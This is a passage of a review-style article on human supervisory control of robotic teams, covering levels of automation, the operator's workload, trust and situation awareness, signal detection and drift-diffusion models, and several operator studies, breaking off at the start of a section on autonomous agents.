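# Human Supervisory Control of Robotic Teams: The Operator, the Autonomous Agents and the Interface

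## What supervisory control is and how it divides into three parts

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches progress and steps in occasionally, while a computer controls the machines from moment to moment. Nuclear plant operators work this way, as do airline pilots when the autopilot is on. In a robotic team, one person or a few people direct several robots that share a mission.

Much of the interest in supervisory control comes from staffing. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering and operations, cites the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) as saying that military drones ordinarily have at least one operator per aircraft. DARPA's CODE programme instead put one mission commander in charge of several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS, and its OFFSET programme considered teams of up to 250 air and ground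 robots. One person cannot choose every route and resolve every near-collision for 250 robots one after another, so the person instead sets the mission's intent and constraints, handles exceptions, and approves actions that require authorisation.

Suppose four drones tour a set of sites, photograph each one and send the images to a single operator in a distant control room, who classifies each image as showing something unusual or not. The drones fly themselves, though the operator can redirect them. This is a simplified version of the application behind *Coordination Strategies for Human Supervisory Control of Robotic Teams*, Jeffrey Peters's 2017 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Santa Barbara. To use invented numbers, if each drone sends an image every two minutes and each image takes 20 seconds to classify, the operator is busy for only 80 seconds in every 120. But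 if all four images arrive together, the last one waits a minute before the operator opens it.

### Definition and neighbouring modes of control

The standard definitions come from *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop. In the strict sense, supervisory control means that one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through sensors, effectors and the surrounding world. Closing the loop means measuring the result of one action and using it to correct the next. A drone holding its altitude in gusty wind does this many times a second, with no person involved.

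The broad sense does not require feedback. It covers any computer that condenses raw data into a summary display or expands a brief command into detailed actions. Control of a drone that flew a stored list of headings and never checked its position would count as supervisory control only in this sense. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor may be unable to tell the strict form from the broad one, because everything the supervisor sees and does passes through the computer. The strict sense is more useful for robotic teams, because an operator cannot safely ignore a robot for long if it cannot correct itself.

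The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. How much the manager must get involved depends on how capable the staff are.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall et al., 2005) places supervisory control in a taxonomy with teleoperation, shared control and traded control. In teleoperation, the person steers continuously, typically with a joystick and a camera feed, so nobody is steering if the person looks away. In shared control, the person and the software shape the same movement simultaneously, as when the operator pushes a drone towards a site and the software bends its path around a mast. In traded control, they take turns. In supervisory control, the person's commands are goals, given at intervals.

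Full autonomy, where no person takes part in the decisions, is at the far end. Sheridan and Hennessy exclude it almost by definition, because the supervisor must keep the power to set subgoals and a supervisory system can therefore never close completely. In practice, one mission can pass through several modes within minutes. For example, an operator of four drones who takes manual control of one is teleoperating that drone while still supervising the other three, probably poorly.

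### Five roles and ten levels

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, lists them in their usual order. The supervisor plans the work before the automation starts, teaches the computer what to do (the 1984 report called this "instructing"), monitors the execution, intervenes when something needs correcting, and learns from the outcome to plan better next time. With the four drones, the operator plans by choosing the sites and their priority, teaches by entering them along with any no-fly areas, and monitors by watching the map and the battery readings. The operator might intervene by sending a drone back for a second look, and might learn over a week of flights that one yard always produces blurred images at dusk.

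The roles operate on different timescales. In the 1984 account, the supervisor makes small adjustments constantly while monitoring, gives new instructions some time after intervening, and applies what was learned to planning only at long intervals. Chen and colleagues observe that how much the supervisor monitors and intervenes depends on the quality of the earlier planning and instruction.

Classifying images does not fit neatly into any of the five, because the operator is working on what the robots bring back and only indirectly supervising the robots. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, include analyzing sensor data among the tasks that operators of robot teams commonly help with, alongside mission planning, path planning, monitoring and target designation. The operator in the example therefore has to divide attention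 between two jobs, supervising the robots and analyzing images.

The share of a job given to the machine is a separate matter from what the person does. It is usually measured on a ten-level scale that Crandall and Cummings credit to Sheridan and William Verplank. The version below paraphrases the one in Chen and colleagues, who adapted it from a 2000 article by Raja Parasuraman and co-authors.

| Level | What the computer does |
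|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it selects the event for reporting |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person as necessary |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time |
| 5 | Acts on its own suggestion if the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
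| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 1 | Gives no help: the person decides and acts |

Suppose a drone has finished at a site and needs to know where to go next. At level 5, the software proposes site 7, and the drone circles until the operator clicks "yes". At level 6, the same proposal appears with a countdown of, say, 15 seconds, after which the drone leaves unless the operator objects. At level 8, the drone goes to site 7 without asking, and the operator finds out by looking it up.

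Suppose the operator is busy studying a difficult image. The level 5 drone wastes battery waiting for a click. The level 6 drone goes ahead unless the operator objects, so a poor choice can go through because the operator wasn't looking. The level 8 drone doesn't interrupt, but the operator may have an outdated idea of where the drones are. An operator with one drone and nothing else to do would hardly notice the step from level 5 to level 6. With four drones and a stream of images, the operator is often looking elsewhere, so it matters a great deal what a drone does when it gets no response.

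Giving a whole team a single number on this scale is risky. The ten levels describe decisions and the selection of actions, and Parasuraman and co-authors set them within four stages of processing: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The four-drone system, for example, flies and photographs at a high level of automation but automates the judgement of each image very little. A higher level is also not automatically better. Chen and colleagues warn that level 10 leaves the person with only a vigilance task, which leads to complacency and then errors.

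### Two loops, and one person to close them

Crandall and Cummings describe a human and a single remote robot as two control loops, one above the other. In the lower loop, the robot combines the operator's latest input with its sensor data, acts on the world through its actuators, and senses again. In the upper loop, the robot sends its status and a view of its surroundings to the interface. The operator interprets this information and sends new input back to the robot through the interface's controls.

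In Crandall and Cummings's test system, participants guided simulated robots through a maze to collect objects. To direct a robot, a participant clicked its button and dragged a goal marker to a place on the map. The robot then computed and displayed a path, which the participant could alter with the mouse. The upper loop ran about once per goal, while the lower loop ran for as long as the robot was moving. Crandall and Cummings call the loops separate but not independent, because a failure in one is likely to cause a failure in the other. In the drone example, a positioning fault in the lower loop might attach the wrong site name to an image, and the operator would then classify the image correctly but report the wrong place.

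Each added robot brings lower loops that keep running, but there is still only one operator. The operator has to attend to a robot to close its upper loop and can attend to only one at a time, so most upper loops are open at any moment. Two quantities describe the single-robot case fairly well: how good the interaction is while the operator attends to the robot, and how well the robot performs while the operator does not. Crandall and Cummings add a third for teams, the efficiency with which the operator divides attention among robots. It accounts for demands that do not arise with one robot, such as the time needed to decide which robot to look at next. Estimates of fan-out, the number of similar robots one operator can supervise effectively, also rely on these quantities.

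In their 1984 report, Sheridan and Hennessy had already described this branching, with one supervisor and one supervisory computer serving many low-level controllers. They were more optimistic about it, calling it a proven principle of organisation in physical and biological systems. That seems right for the computers, but in the two-loop picture the difficulty lies with the supervisor, who is still only one person.

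Crandall and Cummings also draw a link between the robots, then set it aside by assuming that the robots' tasks are independent. The four drones do not quite meet that assumption. If they divide the sites among themselves, a drone that takes site 7 changes what the other three should do, whether or not the operator is watching.

### What belongs to each part

The loops suggest dividing the system into operator, autonomous agents and interface. The operator is the person, including their perception, memory, skill, fatigue, trust and the decisions that result. Human factors researchers and cognitive psychologists study this part, mostly through experiments on people. The autonomous agents are the robots and all the software that determines what they do, from the flight controller that keeps a drone level to the planner that shares out the sites. Researchers in control theory, robotics and operations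 research study these agents, and much of the knowledge in those fields takes the form of algorithms, proofs and simulations. The interface consists of the displays, the controls and the software that determines what the operator perceives and which commands are available. Specialists in human-computer interaction study it, often with usability trials.

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) lists what people and drones communicate through the interface during missions that people oversee. Drones report battery level, position and altitude, and explain their plans and decisions when asked. People tell the drones about the environment, answer questions such as whether an image really shows a victim, and give direct orders such as to stop tracking. They can also widen or narrow a drone's permissions, which changes the level of automation during the mission.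 The interface therefore also has to convey changes in how work is divided between people and drones.

Most components are easy to place. The camera and the route planner belong to the agents, and the map display belongs to the interface. A workable rule for the rest is to classify software by its output. Software that determines what the robots do belongs to the agents, and software that determines what the operator sees or can command belongs to the interface. This rule is harder to apply to two kinds of component.

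An alert filter, which selects what the operator sees, can be both a display feature and a form of automation. In Crandall and Cummings's maze, a warning appeared beside a robot's button in four circumstances, for example when the robot had reached its goal or was carrying an object without orders to leave. No warning meant that the system had assessed the robot's progress as satisfactory. By the rule, the filter is part of the interface, but an operator who relies on it has handed over part of monitoring, one of Sheridan's five roles, and the software needs information about the robots to do this. If the filter also hides whatever it has not selected, it reaches a high level of automation, level 9 on the scale, where the person sees only what the computer selects.

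Some filtering is hard to avoid. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the system to supply all the information appropriate to a decision and no more, and to alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures. Crandall and colleagues (2011) tested a method that computed where operators of several robots ought to direct their attention, and concluded that dictating the computed answer was not enough. Small changes in the operator, the robots or their surroundings could make the model much less accurate, so its predictions should guide operators and leave room for their judgement. It is therefore reasonable to treat a filter that highlights one drone and leaves the others in view as mainly an interface, and one that hides the others as taking the choice away from the operator. Real products combine interfaces with autonomous agents. Kaufmann and colleagues (2022), working on robots for DARPA's underground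 exploration contest, built a video-game-style interface and an autonomous mission assistant for the same supervisor.

The other awkward component is a planner that predicts the operator's choices. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) describes a system close to the four-drone example, but with one vehicle for simplicity. The vehicle visits a region and sends evidence back to a queue. Software suggests how long the operator should spend on each piece of evidence, and the operator decides whether the region holds an anomaly. Because operators make mistakes, the software uses a model of human decision-making to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and combines repeated answers until it reaches the required accuracy. It then picks the vehicle's next region at random, favouring regions where an anomaly seems more likely. The route therefore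 depends on both the operator's answers and the model's estimate of their accuracy.

The rule puts such a planner with the agents because its output is a route, but the planner also contains a model of the operator. Sheridan and Hennessy said in 1984 that an assisting computer must hold a model of the operator's decision style and preferences, and *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) calls a model of the human's mind a critical component missing from the traditional goal-driven robot. If the real operator tires or gets better at the task, the model can stop matching them, and the planner can then send drones to the wrong places with no fault in its algorithm. A simulation would miss the problem if its simulated operator came from the same model.

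The three-part division groups components fairly well by function, but it does not separate the knowledge needed to build them. Objections to designing the parts separately start from this overlap in knowledge.

### Where the division comes from

The staff analogy goes back to a 1967 paper by William Ferrell and Sheridan, and the automation scale to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. The nine experts who met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, in February 1983 for the National Research Council workshop described supervisory control as the third wave of work on human-machine systems. Researchers had first concentrated on displays and controls, then analysed person and machine as a single coupled loop. The third wave came with computers that could control, summarise and advise.

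Sheridan and Hennessy's report contains an early division similar to the three-part one. It distinguishes the human, a "human interactive" computer that communicates with the supervisor, and the "task interactive" computers that run the machinery, and it reproduces a diagram in which these overlap only partly. Misunderstandings can arise where they do not overlap. If the supervisory computer uses an option that the human does not know exists, for instance, the human will mistake a correct action for an error. The workshop offered no general theory. The models it reviewed described single functions, such as monitoring or planning, and none described the supervisor's behaviour as a whole. Decades later, Draper and van Breda (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a NATO report on uninhabited vehicles, still found little information on how best to combine intelligent autonomy with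 human decisions.

Srivastava, Surana and colleagues worked on that problem with a team from engineering, psychology and industry. In their 2013 preprint, they also divide the system into three components, but with different boundaries. The "autonomous system" is the vehicle that flies and collects information, and the "cognitive system" is the operator. A "cognition and autonomy management system" between them contains the advice on timing, the anomaly detection and the vehicle routing. By the output rule, routing belongs with the agents. Srivastava and colleagues had a good reason to put it in the middle component, because in their design the route and the operator's performance affect each other.

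In 2015 Peters, Srivastava and four co-authors published "Human supervisory control of robotic teams: Integrating cognitive modeling with engineering design" in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*. The article has the same subtitle as the preprint, and *Publications of J. R. Peters*, on the research group's website, lists the article under the preprint's full title, so the article and preprint are evidently versions of the same project.

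Peters's dissertation, which followed two years later, groups its methods as operator-focused, sensor-focused and joint, based on what the designer can adjust. The operator-focused methods include ways to order the images waiting for a person. The sensor-focused methods cover where the drones fly, and the joint methods plan drone routes and operator schedules together. The first two groups match the operator and the agents, but the third does not match the interface, because a joint method can change both routes and schedules without changing any display. The interface has no group of its own. Peters places a usability study of a supervisory display, which tracked users' eye movements, among the operator-focused methods.

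## The operator: attention, workload, awareness and trust

The operator of the four drones has to notice a falling battery reading on the map while judging whether a blurred image shows anything unusual. Several disciplines study how well people do this kind of work. Cognitive psychologists study attention, memory and decisions in general, mostly with short laboratory tasks. Human factors researchers study people doing a particular job with its machines, often in simulators. Vision scientists measure what the eye can pick out, such as how far from the centre of gaze a person can still detect a small target.

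The papers all treat attention as scarce. People respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after switching tasks, and Chen and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated robot game in which a switch delayed people by several seconds. Tasks also wait when operators divide their attention poorly, and Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan warn that in military operations this can mean missing the planned time at a target.

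### Workload, awareness, vigilance and trust

Workload is the demand that tasks place on the operator relative to what the operator can handle. Supervising four drones can therefore be a heavier workload for a trainee than for an experienced operator.

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which Chen and colleagues use, these are three separate levels called perception, comprehension and projection. An operator might see that a drone's battery is at 30%, understand that this is too little for its remaining sites, and foresee that the drone will turn back in four minutes with two sites unvisited. An operator can succeed at the first level and fail at the others.

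Vigilance is the capacity to keep watching for something that rarely happens. John Lee and Katrina See define trust in automation as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

An operator's attention, workload, awareness and trust can vary separately. On a quiet night shift, an operator may have very little to do and still not know that a drone stopped ten minutes ago. Another operator may trust the route planner enough to stop checking its routes. That reduces both workload and awareness of the routes, which is a reasonable tradeoff if the planner is good.

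Performance depends on whether the operator's trust matches the machine's reliability. Human factors researchers call over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. Chen and colleagues advise that operators should intervene only when their own decision is more likely to be correct than the automation's. People apply this rule badly, partly because they misjudge their own accuracy. In experiments by Mary Dzindolet and co-workers, participants who decided before seeing an automated target detector's answer tended to keep their own answer, even when it was worse. When the automated answer appeared together with the scene, participants tended to over-rely on it.

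An operator can trust an alarm in two ways. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well while it is silent. In several studies Chen and colleagues review, false alarms mainly reduced compliance, while missed events mainly reduced reliance, which led operators to keep checking for themselves and do worse on their other tasks. However, one experiment found that frequent false alarms reduced both. A meta-analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon found that an unreliable aid was worse than none when its reliability was below about 70%.

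### How researchers measure them

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. It asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), participants filled it in after each experimental condition. The questionnaire is easy to administer and records how hard the work felt. But *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that because people fill it in afterwards, it cannot guide a system that has to react during the mission. A single rating for a 20-minute mission also cannot show a brief peak in workload, such as a minute in which four images arrive together.

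A secondary task measures the operator's spare capacity. For example, the experimenter asks the operator to answer radio messages while supervising the drones, and takes slower answers as a sign that supervision is using more of the operator's capacity. But answering messages adds to the workload, and an operator who gives the messages priority will appear to have spare capacity while neglecting the drones.

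Physiological signals avoid both problems because sensors can record them continuously without asking the operator anything. *Online Multimodal Workload Assessment in Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) lists the usual ones: brain electrical activity (EEG), brain blood oxygenation measured with near-infrared light (fNIRS), variation in the time between heartbeats, skin conductance (which rises with sweating), and pupil size. The teleoperation study above used a webcam to count blinks, a thermal camera to measure facial temperature, and electrodes on two fingers to measure skin conductance.

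None of these signals responds to workload alone. Chen, Wang and Deng (2026) found in *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human-Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions* that skin conductance rose with room temperature while cognitive workload did not change. Pupils react to light, so Karbouj, Gaaloul and Krüger (2026) logged the light level alongside pupil diameter in *GAZELOAD*, a dataset of eye movements during industrial work with robots. Pupils also widen when people spread their attention over a larger area, according to *Broadening of attention dilates the pupil*. This complicates the use of pupil size to measure workload in robot supervision, because adding robots to a map might change both workload and the breadth of attention.

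Deza, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search*, accept that blinks, pupil size and eye movements correlate with mental processing, but caution that it is not fully understood how reliably they indicate an operator's mental state. Aygun, Fu and colleagues have nevertheless built a pupil-based workload detector into a robot's control software. Combining several signals should improve reliability if they do not all respond to the same disturbance.

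Eye tracking also records where a person looks, but it is an imperfect measure of awareness because people can look at something without noticing it. In a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and co-authors, described by Chen and colleagues, participants watched video from an air vehicle and a ground vehicle. Occasionally, the map icon of a target they had already found jumped to a new position. They noticed few of these jumps, and fewest when the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed at the same moment. Psychologists call this failure change blindness. An eye tracker might well have recorded a participant looking at the map before and after a jump they missed.

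A more direct method is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and question the operator about the current state of the mission, what it means and what will happen next. This covers all three of Endsley's levels, but it interrupts the task, relies partly on memory and is hardly possible in a real mission. Counting how many planted changes the operator detects, as Parasuraman and co-authors did, is less disruptive but mostly measures perception.

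Researchers measure vigilance by tracking detections and response times over the course of a watch. This is difficult because the events have to be rare, which leaves few to count. If three real targets appear in an hour, a single miss lowers the detection rate by 33 percentage points.

Trust can be measured with a questionnaire or inferred from behaviour, usually from how often the operator accepts the automation's advice. But acceptance also depends on things other than trust. In a study by Hall Beck and co-workers, 84% of participants underused an automated target detector even though they knew it was better than they were, apparently to keep control of the decision. Other research found that people over-relied on automation when they had several tasks but not when they had one, so operators may accept advice because they are busy.

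### Too much work and too little

An overloaded operator either lets tasks wait or spends less time on each. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which airline pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they relied on the most noticeable cues instead of using all of them and settled for an answer that was good enough.

When people are underloaded, they lose interest and their attention drifts, so they respond slowly when something happens. The classical Yerkes-Dodson law combines the effects of overload and underload. Under this law, performance is best at a middle level of arousal, and that level is lower for difficult tasks. Srivastava and colleagues apply the law to operators by using workload as the measure of arousal.

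They define workload as utilisation, the share of recent time in which the operator was busy. An operator who spends 80 of every 120 seconds on images has a utilisation of about 67%. In their model, the time needed to start a task is shortest at some middle utilisation and grows towards both extremes, while the decision itself takes the same time at any utilisation. Utilisation is convenient for designers because software can compute it from a log of when the operator was working, without sensors. But an hour of easy images and an hour of hard ones count as the same workload.

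The evidence of harm is weaker for low workload than for high workload. Srivastava and colleagues leave boredom out of their model because they found no empirical data to validate the available equations. In an MIT master's thesis, Hart (2010) studied people supervising a network of unmanned vehicles through long missions with little to do, and found that performance did not necessarily suffer. This may be partly because people find ways to cope with dull work, which Hart also studied. It seems safest to treat underload as a risk whose size depends on the person and on how quickly rare events need a response.

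### Signal detection: sensitivity and willingness to say yes

Workload and vigilance affect how well the operator judges images, so researchers need a way to score the judgements. A yes/no question such as "does this image show a person?" has four possible outcomes. If the image shows a person, answering yes is a hit and answering no is a miss. If it does not, answering yes is a false alarm and answering no is a correct rejection.

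The hit rate alone is a poor score, because anyone can reach 100% by always saying yes. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can tell targets from empty images and how readily the person says yes. It assumes that each image produces an impression whose strength varies randomly, following a bell curve. The average strength is higher for images with a target. The operator says yes whenever the impression is stronger than a personal criterion.

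Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% is at the centre, so Z(0.50) = 0. Suppose an operator has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. Z(0.84) is about 0.99 and Z(0.16) is about −0.99, so d′ = 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2. An operator who guesses has equal hit and false alarm rates, so d′ is 0.

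A less cautious colleague might have 93% hits and 31% false alarms. Z then gives about 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is again about 2. The colleague finds more targets only by saying yes more readily. Better images or training might raise d′, whereas changing the instructions would normally just move both operators' criteria.

The criterion matters most when targets are rare. If 50 of 1,000 images contain a target, the operator with 84% hits and 16% false alarms finds 42 targets and raises 152 false alarms, so fewer than a quarter of the yes answers are right. With the same d′ and a stricter criterion, the operator might have 69% hits and 7% false alarms. About a third of the yes answers would then be right, but the operator would miss 15 or 16 targets instead of eight, so the better choice depends on how much harm a miss does.

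The same reasoning applies when hits fall late in a watch. If false alarms fall too, the operator may have become more reluctant to say yes, and d′ may be unchanged.

### Drift-diffusion: speed against accuracy

Signal detection theory has no clock in it. An operator can nearly always answer faster by accepting more errors, so separate analyses of speed and accuracy can mislead, as *Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling* explains. Models of evidence accumulation treat the two together. The most widely applied is the drift-diffusion model:

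dx = μ dt + σ dW

Here x is the evidence so far, positive if it favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". The drift rate μ is the average evidence gained per unit of time, and it is higher for a clear image than for a blurred one. The last term adds random noise, with σ setting its size. An unbiased operator starts at x = 0 and responds when x reaches either +η or −η. The evidence drifts towards the right answer on average, but noise sometimes pushes it to the wrong threshold first.

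The thresholds control the trade-off. Srivastava and colleagues simulated a surveillance mission with μ = 0.3 and σ = 1, in arbitrary units of time. With those values, the standard formulas give:

| Threshold η | Average decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 23% |
| 4 | 11.1 | 8% |
| 6 | 18.9 | 3% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 triples the time and removes about two-thirds of the errors. Raising it from 4 to 6 adds slightly more time than the first step but removes only five or six further errors in every hundred decisions. Srivastava and colleagues choose the threshold by assigning a penalty to each unit of delay and each error, then minimising the expected total. Experimenters can move people's thresholds by asking for speed or accuracy, as *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* notes, while changing the difficulty of the task affects the drift rate.

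The model also covers an operator who must answer at a fixed deadline T. The evidence at that moment has a mean of μT and a standard deviation of σ√T. In the same example, a deadline of 11.1 units puts the mean one standard deviation from zero, so the operator has 84% hits and 16% false alarms. This gives a d′ of 2, the same as the operator in the signal detection example. Under a deadline, d′ grows with the square root of viewing time, so doubling d′ takes four times as long.

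This operator has an error rate of 16% in 11.1 units of time. The operator who was free to stop had an error rate of 8% in the same average time, because a free operator can answer at once when the evidence is clear and spend the time saved on unclear images. The model is the continuous version of the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Supervisory Control for Cyber-Physical Networks* (2018) describes as optimal. So a tool that gives every image the same viewing time may waste some of the operator's ability.

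Srivastava and colleagues use the model's parameters to represent the operator's condition. Fatigue lowers the drift rate, and remembering an earlier visit to the same site shifts the starting point. They borrow a fatigue model in which a fully rested person has a reserve of 2,880 units and loses half a unit for each minute awake. After 16 hours awake, the person has lost 480 units, a sixth of the reserve. A daily rhythm also raises or lowers performance.

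There are reasons to be careful about applying all this to aerial images. Researchers typically use the drift-diffusion model for very fast two-way decisions, according to *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information*, although some have applied it to tasks lasting several seconds. Someone searching a large image gathers little evidence about a target until they look near it, so a steady drift is a rough approximation. And in the simple version above, accuracy approaches 100% if the operator looks for long enough, which is implausible for a blurred photograph. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) gives an alternative called Pew's model, in which the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve:

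P(correct) = p₀ / (1 + e^−(at − b))

Here t is viewing time, and a and b set how steeply and how soon the curve rises. Accuracy levels off at p₀, which can be well below 100%, and after that the operator gains almost nothing by looking longer.

### An aid that advises when to stop searching

People are poor at recognising that point for themselves. Deza and colleagues built an aid that estimates it from the searcher's eye movements. Searchers looked for a person in simulated aerial video from a slowly circling camera and decided whether the person held a weapon. Half of the clips contained a person, and half of those people were armed.

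The team first had to measure how detection depends on viewing time and gaze. In one calibration experiment, 13 participants kept their eyes on a fixed point while a clip appeared for 0.1 to 1.6 seconds. If the clip contained a person, that person was 1, 4, 9 or 15 degrees from the fixed point. This showed how quickly detection declines towards the edge of vision. Each participant completed 12 sessions of 360 clips. In the other experiment, 11 participants moved their eyes freely for 0.2 to 3.2 seconds. Both groups rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence that a person was present and that the person had a weapon.

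Deza and colleagues computed d′ from the answers and fitted three curves that rise steeply and then flatten. The curves predict the proportion of correct answers, one from search time, one from the number of eye movements and one from a "detectability" score. For each point where the eyes rested, the software uses the fixed-gaze data to estimate how visible a target would have been at every place in the image. It then adds the estimates for all the resting points and averages them over the image to get the detectability score. A person who stares at one corner for three seconds can therefore have a long search time but a low detectability score.

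The aid treats a search as complete when all three predictions are close enough to their plateaus, meaning that, given the error bars on the curve, there is more than a 2.5% chance that accuracy is within two percentage points of its maximum. In effect, the aid waits until estimated accuracy is no longer clearly below the best achievable. The team used the weapon curves because weapons took longer to detect than people. Once all three predictions meet the criterion, a red "Explore" signal changes to a green "Move On". If the searcher presses the space bar to move on before then, the aid briefly shows a map of cluttered areas not yet searched. Another key ends the search regardless.

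Eighteen new participants worked for 20 minutes with the aid and 20 minutes without it. Half started with the aid, so that practice would not favour either condition. With the aid, average search time fell from 2.88 to 1.94 seconds per clip, which Deza and colleagues report as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. Hits rose slightly and false alarms fell slightly, but neither change was significant.

The number of clips completed rose much less, by about 7%, from 54.3 to 57.9. At 54 clips in 20 minutes, each clip took roughly 22 seconds, and participants searched for only three of those seconds. They spent the rest on rating scales and on a check at the start of each clip that they were looking at the centre, which some repeatedly failed. The gain might be larger in an operational system with quicker data entry.

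The size of the speed-up is also uncertain, because the averages differ by 0.94 seconds but the accompanying statistical test gives a mean difference of only 0.31 seconds. With only 18 people, the study cannot rule out a small loss of accuracy. The reported spread in weapon hits is compatible with anything from a drop of about three percentage points to a gain of nine.

Participants did not always use the aid as its designers intended. In early versions, some thought the coloured light showed whether a target was present, so the team had to rewrite the instructions. Two or three people said they felt pressure to finish before the light changed. Participants rarely used the map of unsearched areas, and more than half called it unhelpful or confusing.

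The aid also needs new calibration curves for each kind of target and scene, and producing them took many hours of testing here. In the experiment, it was given the correct zoom and clutter level for every clip. Real targets are also rarer than the experiment's one in two. Deza and colleagues argue that their curves can be adjusted for this, because d′ should not depend on how common targets are, but they had not tested the adjustment.

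Supervisors in military command and control can miss important information among many displays. Sasangohar (2026) reports a simulation test of a gaze-based aid that guides their attention.

### When the number of robots changes

Most experiments on workload keep the number of robots fixed, but in the field robots fail, leave and join. Hunt and colleagues tested whether the operator's workload depends on the number of robots a moment earlier. They ran two online studies with a total of 34 participants. In each seven-second clip, a swarm of simulated drones in four colours moved across a map, and one drone vanished between two and four seconds in. Participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

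The first study showed 16 people clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, with the number changing by at most two between clips. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of the change, but workload ratings did. Compared with participants whose swarm had stayed the same size, those who had just seen a slightly smaller swarm gave equal or lower ratings, and those who had just seen a slightly larger one gave equal or higher ratings. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as "easing in" when the swarm grows and a "residue" of workload when it shrinks.

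The second study, with 18 people, used 8 to 24 drones and changed the number by up to 16. Changes of four gave a similar pattern of workload ratings. With changes of eight or more, the differences in workload faded, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change startles operators into a mental reset. Several participants described big jumps as surprising or stressful.

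The reset is plausible, though the data do not establish it. The original hypothesis was that larger jumps would move workload further from the no-change level, but the ratings showed the opposite. A simpler explanation for the small changes may be that people who give ratings every few seconds stay close to their previous answer. This would produce both the easing in and the residue without any difference in mental effort. It would also fit the unchanged accuracy, though it would not easily explain why the effect disappears for large jumps. Hunt and colleagues call the results of the first study modest.

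The clips also involve no commands. Spotting a vanished drone gets harder with each drone added to the map, but Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could usually flag the loss automatically. They expect real operators to spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The effort this takes depends on how many decisions the robots need from a person. Twenty drones that accept one group order could take less effort to direct than four that each need a route, even if the twenty are harder to watch. The advice to add robots gradually therefore has some support for monitoring but remains untested for assigning tasks.

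### Experience and the timing of interventions

Operators rely on both awareness and trust when deciding when to step in, and experience affects both. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise one simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel maps. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. The simulator came from an Australian team that had competed in DARPA's underground exploration contest. Participants all saw the same recorded robot behaviour and could intervene once per map by placing a waypoint, a location for the robot to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

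Novices stepped in earliest, usually at an obvious sign such as the robot stopping near a wall. Intermediate and experienced participants waited until closer to the moment when the robot was truly stuck, which the designers had defined as ten seconds without escape. One experienced participant thought the robot might have freed itself if they had waited longer. Experienced participants also placed their waypoints more consistently and directed the robot away from the trouble, whereas in one scenario novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow tunnel.

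The robot covered more ground after experienced and intermediate participants intervened than it did alone, but it did not do significantly better after novices intervened. On one map it did better alone than with human help, because its real mistake came near the end of the mission and only a few participants recognised and corrected it.

Confidence did not rise steadily with skill. Among the 19 people who answered, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, intermediates at 4.2 and experienced participants at 6.8. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lee and Neville Moray in which operators took manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation. The novices' early interventions fit that pattern, although Jiang and colleagues did not measure trust directly.

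Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that five experienced operators are a small group. They also appear to have treated 108 interventions as separate observations in their statistical tests, although only 27 people made them, which makes the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Allowing only one intervention may also have changed behaviour, since people had a reason to save it. With several robots, each unnecessary intervention would also take attention away from the other robots, an effect this experiment could not show.

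Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask when it needed help. That would relieve the operator of some monitoring, but only if the robot can detect that it is stuck.

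## The autonomous agents: what the robots do while unattended

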